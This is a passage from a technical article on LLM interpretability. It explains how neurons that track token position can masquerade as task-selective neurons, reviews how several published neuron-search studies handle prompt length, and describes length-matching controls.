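P reaches the limit because it is on at exactly the positions where A has the larger share. If a neuron's activations cover a range of width $r$ instead of 1, the limit is $r \times \mathrm{TV}$. Apart from sampling error, the same limit applies to a neuron that also responds to content, as long as its average activation at each position is the same in both families.

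M's difference of 0.8 is above the limit, so at least 0.2 of it must come from something other than the read position (the true amount is 0.5). That other source may not be arithmetic; it could be the presence of digits, for instance. A difference below the limit is uninformative because either a weak task neuron or a position neuron could produce it. If the families share no lengths, the limit is 1, so a position neuron can match T's score exactly.

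With few prompts and many different lengths, the total variation distance is large even for families with no systematic difference in length. Two sets of 100 prompts, drawn from the same uniform distribution over 40 lengths, will typically have a distance of about 0.35. But a neuron would have to switch on and off at an arbitrary collection of positions to reach that limit. A tighter limit applies to a neuron whose activation only rises or only falls with position. It is the largest gap, at any position, between the share of one family's prompts that have ended by then and the share of the other's. For the two random sets, this gap would typically be a little over 0.1. In the main example it is 0.6, the same as the total variation distance, so chance in sampling doesn't explain P's difference there.

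### Pooling over the whole prompt

Averaging activations over all tokens can make different position neurons look task-selective than reading only the last token does. Suppose a neuron is on at the first 10 tokens of any text and off afterwards. Its mean is $10/20 = 0.5$ on a 20-token prompt and $10/50 = 0.2$ on a 50-token prompt, so it looks selective for the task with the shorter prompts. A last-token reading would be 0 in both cases and would never select this neuron. Because the average for a purely positional neuron depends only on the prompt's length, it can't distinguish tasks whose prompts are the same length.

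Mean pooling also makes the measured strength of a genuine response depend on prompt length. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that mean pooling dilutes signals present on only a few tokens. A neuron that fires once with an activation of 1, on a word such as "subtract", averages 0.05 over 20 tokens and 0.02 over 50.

Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to produce a high value. Suppose a neuron fires on 2 per cent of tokens at random, regardless of position or task. The probability that it fires at least once is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$ in 20 tokens and $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$ in 50. Its maximum is therefore high almost twice as often on the longer prompts. A search for position neurons would not flag this neuron, because its firing doesn't depend on position.

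### Different layouts with equal lengths

Two families can have identical lengths and still differ in where the important words come. Suppose a researcher compares addition with subtraction, using one template for each:

*Please add 14 to 23 and write down only the number that you get as the answer.*

*Here are two numbers, 23 and 14. Write down what you get when you subtract.*

If each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, both prompts have 18 tokens, but the operation word is at position 2 in the first and position 17 in the second. A researcher who records activations at the operation word therefore reads every addition prompt at position 2 and every subtraction prompt at position 17. The total variation distance between the two tasks' read positions is 1, even though the distance between their prompt lengths is 0.

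Both last-token readings come from position 18, so a neuron that follows absolute position has the same activation in each. But the operation word is 16 tokens back in the addition prompt and 1 token back in the subtraction prompt. A neuron that responds to any recent instruction verb could therefore be on for "subtract" and off for "add" without distinguishing between the operations.

Layout also covers the form of a prompt, such as whether it gives instructions or worked examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared these two styles and found that on average they shared 73 per cent of the attention heads it identified for a task. Some of the remaining heads presumably depend on the form of the prompt, although the selection may also be noisy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists some MLP neurons whose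 descriptions mention formatting, including the marker that opens a chat message header. If one family of prompts puts its worked examples in separate chat messages and the other uses a single message, the mean-pooled activations of these neurons will differ between the families.

### The first token

The first token of a text often has activations far outside the normal range, almost regardless of which token it is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, over 98 per cent of tokens produced extreme values in a few units of the residual stream when they came first, but rarely did so at later positions.

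In their explanation, the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1 and the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes the token's vector towards one direction. An early MLP block then amplifies the vector's component along that direction, roughly in proportion to the component's square.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the amplification to individual neurons in six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron (number 1417 of the 8,192 in the second MLP block) produces nearly all of the extreme output, while in the other five models two or three neurons do. One coordinate of the block's input triggers the neuron in Llama-3.2-1B. Its value is about 8.8 at the first token and roughly 1 or less at the others. Both factors of the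 gated activation grow with this coordinate, so their product grows with its square. Mao and colleagues found the pattern in strings of five random tokens with no beginning-of-text token, so neither meaning nor a special token can explain it. Rotary models therefore have MLP neurons that respond to at least one absolute position, the first.

A position neuron can dominate a contrast between tasks if the researcher averages activations over all tokens. Suppose the neuron's activation is 200 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else. Its mean is about 10 on a 20-token prompt and 4 on a 50-token prompt, a difference of 6, while an ordinary neuron's means might differ by less than 1. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that under the causal mask, later text cannot affect the state of a fixed first token. The first activation is therefore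 200 in every prompt that opens with the same token, and the mean is almost exactly 200 divided by the prompt's length. Because the mean varies so little among prompts of similar length, Welch's $t$ can be enormous. Max pooling gives 200 for every prompt, which hides any response the neuron has to the task at later tokens.

Reading only the last token avoids both problems. Leaving the first token out of the pool can too, and *BOS Summary* (2026) does this with the beginning-of-text token when it averages a prompt's hidden states. Deleting the beginning-of-text token from the input is less reliable. It worked in three of the Gemma models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), where the extreme values appeared only when that token was present. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that in models trained without a fixed beginning-of-text token, the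 heavy attention that usually accompanies these values falls on whatever token comes first. Leaving out the first token may not be enough, because Sun and colleagues report that full stops and line breaks can also trigger the amplification, so two families with different numbers of sentences could still differ.

### Position neurons in a ranked list

Even a small share of position neurons can fill much of a list of "task neurons". Suppose a model has 50,000 neurons and the list takes the top 1 per cent, or 500. Of the 50,000, 100 are task-selective with scores above P's, 300 behave like P, and the other 49,600 respond to neither task nor position. Among that many unresponsive neurons, the highest $|t|$ will be between 4 and 5, so all 300 position neurons, with scores of about 10.6, make the list. They fill 60 per cent of it despite being only 0.6 per cent of the model. The other 200 places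 go to the 100 task neurons and to 100 unresponsive neurons that scored well by chance.

If the researcher then describes or ablates the whole list, they are mostly studying position. A real but noisy task neuron with a $t$ of 8 would rank below all 300 position neurons. If the list were cut to the top 300, 200 of them would still be position neurons. The figure of 300 position neurons is only an illustration, but a researcher who hasn't checked can't assume the real number is small.

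### More prompts, smaller p-values and held-out prompts

With 1,000 prompts per family instead of 100, P's difference stays at 0.6, but its $t$ rises from 10.6 to about 33. The $t$ of weaker position neurons rises too. For example, a neuron might have a small step in its activation after token 40 and so much unrelated noise that position explains only 5 per cent of its variance over the 200 prompts. With 100 prompts per family, its $t$ is about 1.9, too low to distinguish it from the unresponsive neurons. With 1,000, its $t$ is about 6, higher than any unresponsive neuron is likely to reach by chance. The extra prompts remove the chance entries from the list, but they add weak position neurons along with weak task neurons.

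A small $p$-value doesn't help because it rules out the wrong alternative. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if both families' activations came from the same distribution. Rejecting that hypothesis is correct, since P is on more often at the end of arithmetic prompts. Even after correcting for 50,000 comparisons, P's $p$-value would be below $10^{-14}$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistics can reduce, from a mismatch between the quantity a study measures and the claim it makes. Here the quantity is the difference in activation between two sets of prompts, and the claim is about arithmetic.

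The same paper recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights, to see whether the method finds something when there is nothing to find. This is a good general check, but it could easily miss P. Training produces both position neurons and task neurons, so the random network may lack P just as it lacks T. Shuffling the family labels doesn't catch P either, because it breaks the labels' link to length as well as their link to task.

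Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, applied strict versions of several of these checks. They compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and read activations at the last token. About a third of all MLP neurons passed a corrected threshold of $p < 0.0001$ together with a large effect size. The top neurons also kept their classification in all five rounds of cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data. But the paper's sample recall question has 6 words, and its sample reasoning question has 17. If the other prompts differ as much, a neuron that switches on between those lengths would separate the families perfectly and pass the same checks. It seems more likely that a third of the neurons respond to some broad difference between the prompts, such as length or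 wording, than that a third are specialised for recall or reasoning. (Fartale and colleagues also ran ablations, which are a separate kind of evidence.)

Held-out prompts from the same templates have the same difference in length, so P also passes a held-out test. In a fresh set of 200 prompts, its expected difference is again 0.6, and a rule that labels a prompt "arithmetic" whenever P is on will be right about 80 per cent of the time. *SelectInfer* (2026) used a similar kind of consistency to identify "task-specific neurons". It split each dataset into ten chunks of ten prompts, took the 40 per cent of neurons most active in each chunk, and found average overlaps of 58.6 to 69.5 per cent between chunks of the same dataset. Position neurons can contribute to that overlap because prompts in different chunks of one dataset tend to have similar lengths.

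Holding out whole templates is a stricter test. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps templates separate in its cross-validation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether a model's internal state reveals errors, holds out a whole error type because surface cues such as length can correlate with the label by construction. New templates can expose a neuron that depends on one template's layout or wording, but they won't expose P if the new arithmetic templates are also longer than the new possession templates.

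## How published searches for task neurons handle prompt length

A paper's methods often show whether position neurons could have entered its list of task neurons. The table gives the relevant details for five searches from three papers. The first four scored units of the residual stream, and the fifth scored MLP neurons.

| Search | Prompts | Read site and pooling | Score | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
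| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, 12 words each | Last token | Welch's $t$ on activation size, positive values only | Every input cut to at most 12 tokens |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, arithmetic | 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones | Mean over all tokens | As above | None reported |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, false beliefs | 10 stories about false beliefs and 10 about outdated photographs or records | Mean over all tokens | As above | Same instructions and layout, no token counts |
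| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena | Last token | Welch's $t$ on absolute activation | Nearly identical sentences in each pair |
| *SelectInfer* | 100 prompts from each of three datasets | Sum over tokens, divided by the number of tokens | Top 40 per cent by absolute activation | None reported |

### Sentences and strings of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe their sentences and non-word strings as matched in length because each has 12 words. Matching the word count would have done little to control for position if they had given the models the whole strings. A tokenizer has no entry for an invented word such as "detlerence", from one of their samples, so it splits the word into several tokens. Twelve non-words might take 25 or 30 tokens, compared with 12 to 15 for a sentence. The last tokens of the two types of string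 would then be at completely different positions, and a position neuron could score as well as a perfect language neuron.

The appendix to the published version gives no token counts but states that every input was cut to at most 12 tokens. Twelve separate words take at least 12 tokens, so every input is exactly 12 tokens long after the cut, and all 480 readings come from the same absolute position. A unit that follows only absolute position has the same activation on every input, so this contrast can't select it.

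Cutting the inputs creates a different mismatch. If each word of a sentence takes one token and each non-word takes two, the model would read the whole sentence in the paper's sample pair (71 characters) but only the first six non-words (31 characters). A neuron that tracks the number of characters on the line, like the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would distinguish the sentence from the non-words, as would a neuron that counts words or one that responds to fragments of words.

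A second experiment makes these explanations less likely. The team tested the selected units on four new kinds of input. These were sentences, scrambled real words, sentences with non-words in place of the content words, and scrambled versions of those non-word sentences. The units' responses resembled those of the human language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. Scrambled real words should split into about as many tokens as sentences do, so a count of words or characters would not explain a stronger response to sentences. The team also tried equations, C++ code and random characters, this time matching the number of tokens, and the units again responded more to language. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the responses of most of these units.

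### Sums and stories averaged over all tokens

The arithmetic search in the same paper is more exposed to differences in prompt length. It uses numbers from 100 to 200 for the hard sums and from 1 to 20 for the easy ones. The paper calls this a verbal format, but the samples print the numbers as digits. One hard prompt has the problem 151 + 192 and the answer 343, and one easy prompt has 7 + 15 and the answer 22.

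These prompts can match in length for one model but not another, because tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 2's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, while Llama 3's keeps up to three digits together. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models from both families. If every word and symbol counts as one token, the hard sample has 16 tokens in Llama 2 and the easy one has 12, so length is confounded with difficulty. In Llama 3, both samples have 10 tokens.

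With mean pooling, a four-token difference in prompt length can affect which units look selective. If a unit's activation equals the token's position, its mean is 8.5 over a 16-token hard sum and 6.5 over a 12-token easy sum, so it will look selective for hard sums. A unit with one huge activation at the first token would look selective for easy sums instead, so a search that keeps only units with higher means on hard sums would exclude it. Reading only the last token would not solve the problem by itself, because that token is at position 16 in the hard sums and position 12 in the easy ones.

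The false-belief contrast looks better matched in length, at least in the samples. The two stories have 38 and 36 words, both questions have 10, and the same instructions come before each. But with only ten stories in each family, a few long ones could produce a consistent difference in length, and the paper doesn't report token counts. The stories are public, so running them through the tokenizers would check this.

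After each of the three searches, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1 per cent of units and compared the damage with that from ablating random units. The table shows average scores over the ten models in each test.

| Units selected for | Test | Intact model | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Three language benchmarks | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
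| Hard arithmetic | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs | Questions about who believes what | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

Removing the language units had a large effect on the models, even when as few as 0.125 per cent of all units were removed. This alone doesn't show that the units are specific to language, since a model may also need its position units to process text. The paper notes that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. The language search took every reading at the same position, which is better evidence that it didn't pick out position units.

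For arithmetic, removing the selected units lowered scores by only 1.4 points more than removing random ones, and two-thirds of that gap came from one model, Phi-3.5-Mini. For false beliefs, there was almost no gap overall. The paper reports specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social inference in four. These weaker results may be due to the weaker length control, or most of these models may have no specialised units for these abilities. Jamaa and colleagues later tested this kind of selection more thoroughly.

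### Pairs of nearly identical sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoid most of the problem through their choice of prompts. They used a benchmark of minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one respect, such as the form of a single word. One pair contrasts "Craig explored that grocery store" with the same sentence ending in "stores". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that such pairs need careful construction to control for length and word frequency. The benchmark does this with templates, but the resulting sentences vary little in structure and some have implausible meanings.

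The two sentences of a pair may have different numbers of tokens. "Stores" is probably one token in most models, but the plural of a rarer noun may take one more token than the singular. If the ungrammatical sentences had the plural more often, their last token would tend to come slightly later.

*BLiMP* (2019) includes complementary sets wherever possible, which offer a way to check how much length matters. In one set the noun changes, and in the other the determiner changes, as in "Rachelle had bought those chair". Words such as "that" and "those" are common enough to be single tokens, so the sentences in each pair of the second set should be the same length. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the selected units were the same for both sets. Differences in token length could therefore account for at most about 14 per cent of the units from the first set, and sampling error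 probably explains some of those.

They also tested whether the units respond to any unexpected word. They replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with another of similar frequency and length, then ran the search on these new pairs. The selected units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, compared with 15 to 23 per cent between different types of agreement and about 1 per cent by chance. Part of what the agreement types share may therefore be a general response to odd wording. The replacements were within three characters of the original words, but a word with three more letters can easily take another token, so the sentences in a pair may differ in token count.

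The design's main limit is that it tests a narrow range of positions. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the benchmark's sentences average fewer than ten tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of any text. Sensitivity to position alone can't separate the two sentences of a pair, but a neuron that responds to grammar only near the start of a text would pass every check above. Some evidence suggests that the selected units are not limited in this way. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the search on three other benchmarks, with different sentence lengths, the selected units overlapped with the originals more than chance would predict. But varying sentence length is a much weaker test than placing the same sentences several hundred tokens into a document.

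Setting the top 1 per cent of units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, but the drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and only 0.8 in DeepSeek. When the team zeroed the top 5 per cent, accuracy fell by 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random units. When they set the top 1 per cent to an average value instead of zero, it fell by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. These results leave some doubt about how much the models depend on the selected units, but they don't make a positional explanation more likely.

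### Datasets of very different lengths

*SelectInfer* loads only the most useful neurons so that language models can run on devices with little memory. Its search uses no contrast and takes the most active 40 per cent of neurons in each layer, whatever makes them active.

The prompts are questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA), German sentences to translate into English (WMT16), and news articles to summarise (CNN/DailyMail). The first two kinds are usually a sentence or two long, while the articles often run to hundreds of words. The paper doesn't report or match the lengths. It averages each neuron's activation over the prompt's tokens, but a neuron that switches on after token 100 would still have a much higher average on an article than on a question.

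The paper's case for task-specific neurons rests on comparing the overlap within a dataset, 58.6 to 69.5 per cent, with the overlap between different tasks, only 24 to 26 per cent. Before asking whether length could explain this gap, one has to ask whether the gap exists. In an earlier section, the paper reports that the top 40 per cent of neurons overlap by 68 to 72 per cent between tasks, and takes this as evidence of a general-purpose core. It doesn't define overlap or explain why the two cross-task figures differ, and the meaning of 24 to 26 per cent depends heavily on the definition:

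- If overlap is the share of one task's selected neurons that the other task also selects, two random sets would overlap by 40 per cent. The tasks would have to be avoiding each other's neurons, which contradicts the earlier figure.
- If it is the number of neurons selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for either, random sets would overlap by $0.16/0.64 = 25$ per cent. The cross-task figure would then be exactly what chance predicts, which is also hard to reconcile with a general-purpose core.
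- If it is a share of all the neurons in a layer, then 24 to 26 per cent of the layer is 60 to 65 per cent of each selected set. That is about the same as the overlap within a task, assuming that the within-task figures are shares of the selected sets.

Under the last definition, almost no task-specificity would be left for position to explain. Under the other two, the difference in length between the datasets could still be a cause.

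The method can still be useful. Llama-3.2-3B answered 11.6 per cent of questions in a reading test exactly right with the selected 70 per cent of its neurons loaded, and 0.3 per cent with a random 70 per cent loaded. Both runs used the same procedure for choosing which loaded neurons to compute. A neuron that the model needs on long inputs is worth loading for summarisation even if it does nothing specific to summaries. The problem arises only if someone takes "task-specific" to describe what the neurons compute.

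*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a design that is less likely to mistake position neurons for task neurons. It scored each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the probability of the correct answer, relative to the other options, instead of by its activation. A neuron that follows position without affecting the choice of answer should score close to zero. Every task had the same multiple-choice layout, with one worked example and four options, and every question appeared in three versions with the options in a different order. Reordering moves the correct answer while keeping the length about the same, so neurons that merely favour one place in the list shouldn't score well consistently. A position neuron that the model needs in order to find the options could still score highly, and the neurons selected for two tasks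 could still differ because the tasks' questions have different lengths. The selection also used only five examples per task.

### Weights sensitive to theory-of-mind questions

No published study appears to have shown that a claimed task neuron was really a position neuron, but few studies have looked, so this is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. The closest case concerns weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for the weights that matter most for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe.

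The researchers estimated how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on theory-of-mind questions. They then took the weights that mattered for these questions but not for ordinary web text, and replaced them with an average value. Changing at most about 5 in every 100,000 weights lowered average accuracy on theory-of-mind questions from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9 to 43.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Random changes had no comparable effect. The researchers tried many cut-offs for each model and reported the one that lowered accuracy the most, so the drops are probably somewhat exaggerated.

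"Theory-of-mind weights" is a poor name for the most sensitive weights, because they were closely tied to attention and changing them affected other abilities too. They had a strong pattern in the matrices that produce queries and keys, and they mostly affected the pairs of coordinates with the largest values, which in rotary models tend to be the ones that rotate slowly. Changing them made the models worse at repeating passages of up to 100 tokens, especially long ones, and lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B got better at one type of false-belief question, from 87.5 to 96.0 per cent, although its average fell.

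This may be partly because Wu and colleagues measured the model's error only at the final token for the theory-of-mind questions, but at every token for the web text. Weights that help a model predict the last token of a structured prompt on any topic could therefore remain after the subtraction. Final-token errors on other questions of the same length and layout would have been a better comparison.

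It is also uncertain whether the changes damaged position encoding. In a sample of readings, rotary encoding changed the angle between queries and the first token's key by 0.1 degrees, while changing the weights moved it by 2.8 degrees. Wu and colleagues conclude that the damage overwhelms the positional information. The numbers fit at least as well with damage to the heavy attention that many heads give the first token, which need not involve the position of any other token. Jamba, their one model without rotary encoding, showed no loss on theory of mind, but it also differs from the others because most of its layers use something other than attention.

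In a Stevens Institute of Technology release about the journal version of the study, one of the researchers says the results suggest that models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". It seems safer to conclude only that the weights help models use earlier text, which they need to do for questions about beliefs and for many other tasks.

### Questions to ask of a paper

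A missing length control leaves a result open without refuting it. The arithmetic units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected may well respond to arithmetic, and some of the neurons in *SelectInfer* may be specific to their tasks. These questions help to identify what remains open in any such study:

1. Does the paper count length in tokens, separately for each model? Equal numbers of words or characters are not enough. If the prompts are public, run each model's tokenizer on them and compare the two distributions. If length alone predicts the task, the study needs a length-matched control.
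2. At which token does it record activations? The answer may be in an appendix or only in the code. Look for truncation, chat templates and padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts in a batch to the same length. A careless script can read a padding token as the last token of a short prompt.
3. How does it reduce the activations to one number? Both a mean and a maximum can differ with prompt length alone. If the paper uses a mean, check whether it includes the first token.
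4. Do the families have the same layout? Compare the position of the decisive word and its distance from the read site, as well as the number of sentences, line breaks and worked examples. Cutting inputs to the same number of tokens can leave all of these different.
5. What range of positions do the prompts cover? A narrow range makes confounding less likely, but it also limits the claim to that range. A neuron that distinguishes two tasks at token 10 may not do so at token 500.

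## Matching prompts by length

In the arithmetic example, neuron P scored well only because more arithmetic prompts than possession prompts ended after token 40. A length-matched control compares prompts that end at the same positions. The total variation distance between the two families' length distributions is then zero, so a purely positional neuron can't produce a difference at the last token. Every way of equalising the lengths has a drawback, though, and prompts of equal length can still differ in ways other than the task.

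### Counting tokens and recording read sites

Researchers should count tokens in the exact input that the model receives. For a chat model, this includes the chat template, the markers that show where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library, shows that models that share a base model can have different templates. If every prompt is a single user message, the template adds the same number of tokens to each. It can add different numbers if only one family of prompts has standing instructions at the start or spreads its worked examples over several messages. An optional setting also adds the markers that open the model's reply, so the last token of every prompt is then part of the template.

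A common bug duplicates the beginning-of-text token. Chat templates usually include this token, and some tokenizers add another when a script tokenizes the formatted text, which shifts every later token by one position. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on a Mistral model performed at chance with the duplicated token, and that fixing the bug changed both the score and the choice of layer. If only one prompt family passes through the faulty script, the bug creates a difference in length between families.

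The next step is to record the position of every read site and the token there. Batching makes it easy to record the wrong position. A 12-token prompt in a batch with a 38-token prompt occupies 38 places, 26 of them padding. If the padding is on the left, the last real token is in place 38, but its position should be recorded as 12 because it is still the prompt's twelfth token. According to Hugging Face's *Glossary*, an attention mask keeps the model from attending to padding, and the library creates position indices automatically when a script doesn't supply them. These indices are worth checking, since they may not start at the first real token. Ordinary batch padding doesn't match prompts by length, because the model still processes a 12-token prompt as 12 tokens.

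Researchers have to repeat the token count for every model because tokenizers split numbers differently. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used four-digit codes that took five tokens in Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 but three in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2.

### A classifier that sees only length

A simple way to measure the confound is to train a classifier to guess a prompt's family from its token count alone and test it on held-out prompts. Two common scores are accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses, and AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random prompt from family A higher than a random prompt from family B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the arithmetic example, accuracy and AUROC are both 0.8.

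The accuracy has a direct link to the limit on position neurons. The best possible length-only rule guesses, at each length, whichever family has the larger share of prompts there. With families of equal size, it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\max\left(p_A(\ell),\,p_B(\ell)\right) = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.6. For any length-only classifier with accuracy $a$, the distance is at least $2a-1$, apart from sampling error. If the read site is not the last token, the classifier should use the read site's position instead of the prompt's length.

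Logistic regression is the usual classifier, but it can only find a trend that steadily rises or falls with length. Suppose every prompt in A has 40 tokens, while half of those in B have 20 and half have 60. A decision tree could use token count to identify the family perfectly, but logistic regression would do no better than chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) checked for such nonlinear patterns when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657 with logistic regression, and none of the nonlinear models did better.

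### Pairs and bins

Strict pairing matches each prompt in one family with a prompt of exactly the same token count in the other, and discards unmatched prompts. In the arithmetic example, if the token counts allow it, all 20 long possession prompts (those that end after token 40) can be paired, as can all 20 short arithmetic prompts. This leaves 40 prompts per family, half of them long.

The table shows the differences before and after matching for P, for the task-selective neuron T, and for neuron M, which responds to both task and position. The last column gives the results for an alternative to matching that keeps all 200 prompts but shuffles the family labels among prompts of similar length.

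| Neuron | Difference, all 200 prompts | Difference, 80 matched prompts | Expected difference, labels shuffled within each length group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| T | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| M | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

After matching, P is on for half of the prompts in each family, so its mean difference is zero. M's means are 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference of 0.5 equals its response to the task.

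Pairing discards 60 per cent of the prompts here. With families of equal size, it can keep at most a share $1-\mathrm{TV}$ of them. Having fewer prompts makes every score noisier. Cutting 100 prompts per family to 40 multiplies a typical $t$ by about 0.63, so a real task neuron with a $t$ of 6 would drop to 3.8, below the 4 to 5 that the highest-scoring of 50,000 unresponsive neurons reaches by chance. Analysing the differences within pairs can recover some of the lost precision. Welch's $t$ for M falls from 28.1 to 8.8, but M's difference is exactly 0.5 in every pair because position contributes equally to both prompts.

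Comparing texts of exactly equal length can reveal that a measure depends on length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested how well several methods capture the number of separate statements in a text. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct number, better than two of the three probes the study trained on sentence embeddings. But on pairs of exactly equal length, an existing tool called CPIDR scored only 0.416, where chance is 0.5, while the probes still performed well.

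Matching within length bins discards fewer prompts than matching exact lengths. The researcher divides the range of lengths into intervals and keeps equal numbers of prompts from both families in each one. Lengths can still differ within a bin, however. If every possession prompt in the bin from 21 to 30 tokens has 22 tokens and every arithmetic prompt has 29, the counts match, but a neuron that switches on at token 25 still separates the families. A neuron that switches only once can differ between the families only in the bin that contains the switch, so the difference in how often it is active can't exceed that bin's share of the prompts. Bins should therefore be narrowest where prompts are most common and at short lengths, where Ruscio and colleagues found that the positional signal changes fastest.

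Shuffling labels among prompts of the same length avoids discarding prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for its probes, because hidden states early in a chain of reasoning succeeded in its tests more often than later ones. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a control probe could learn only each position's success rate. In the arithmetic example, the shuffle leaves P's difference at 0.6, so length explains all of it, while T's difference falls from 1.0 to an average of 0.36. The method still needs prompts from both families at each length, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

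### Reasoning and recall questions of similar length

Shaheen Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* shows how hard matching can be with existing datasets. Nabi wanted to know whether a single direction in a model's hidden states separates reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts, and whether that direction remains after reinforcement learning. Nabi read the hidden state at the last prompt token in each of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers, and counted tokens after applying the same template to every prompt.

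The first comparison used 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 14,267 short factual questions from PopQA. Token length alone predicted which dataset a prompt came from with an accuracy of 0.965 and an AUROC of 0.994. The total variation distance between the two length distributions was therefore at least about 0.93, so a position neuron could have looked almost perfectly selective for reasoning.

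Nabi next tried strict pairing, which left 20 examples. The two groups still looked separate in a plot of the hidden states, but 20 examples are far too few to test a classifier with 1,024 inputs. Nabi therefore added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The four datasets had 160,624 examples, or 97,477 after removing duplicates. Nabi then matched prompts by length in bins ten tokens wide, which produced 200 reasoning prompts and 200 recall prompts.

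| Classifier, tested on the 400 matched prompts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token length only | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Word frequencies only | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| One direction in the hidden states | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| All 1,024 hidden-state values | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| All 1,024 values, random labels | 0.488 | 0.482 |

The bins removed much, but not all, of the length difference. An accuracy of 0.648 implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.3, so a neuron whose activation depends only on position could still show a difference of roughly 0.3 of its range.

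A bigger problem is that the word-frequency classifier, which has no access to the language model, made only about 16 errors on the 400 prompts, compared with one for the hidden-state direction. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to rare ones. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words whatever their length, so matching length did not isolate the task. Nabi calls this a central limitation and claims only that one direction separates these particular groups of prompts. Nabi also argues that the hidden states contain more than surface vocabulary, since they separate the prompts more accurately than word counts do. This may be true, but the extra information could be word order or layout, which TF-IDF ignores.

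The study examined directions in one small model. A direction can combine all 1,024 values at a layer, so its perfect score isn't evidence that any single neuron separates the two groups. The study also doesn't show how many neurons would lose their selectivity after matching. The results for length and word frequency describe the prompts, so they would be the same in a study of neurons that used these 400 prompts and the same tokenizer. Both classifiers run in seconds and are a good first check for any pair of families.

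### Writing prompts that match

Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid most of the loss. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe a dataset with a single template, in which a war lasts from one year to a later one. Every prompt has the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role throughout. For a contrast between tasks, the template has to work for both families:

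*Ana had 9 keys and gave 4 to Ben. How many keys does Ana have now?*

*Ana had 9 keys and gave 4 to Ben. Who has the keys Ana gave away?*

If every word, number and punctuation mark is one token, both prompts have 18 tokens, and the question word is at position 11 in each. They also share a story, so most of the vocabulary matches. The names and nouns that can fill a given slot all have to be the same number of tokens long, so they need to be checked with each model's tokenizer.

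Matching prompts by length limits their variety. All the readings come from position 18, and a neuron that responds to arithmetic in this template may not do so in ordinary word problems. Using several templates of different lengths, each with a version for both families, reduces this problem. For natural text, Haklay and colleagues label spans by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject despite their different lengths. These labels let researchers compare activations at corresponding places, but they don't match the absolute positions.

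### Adding and cutting tokens

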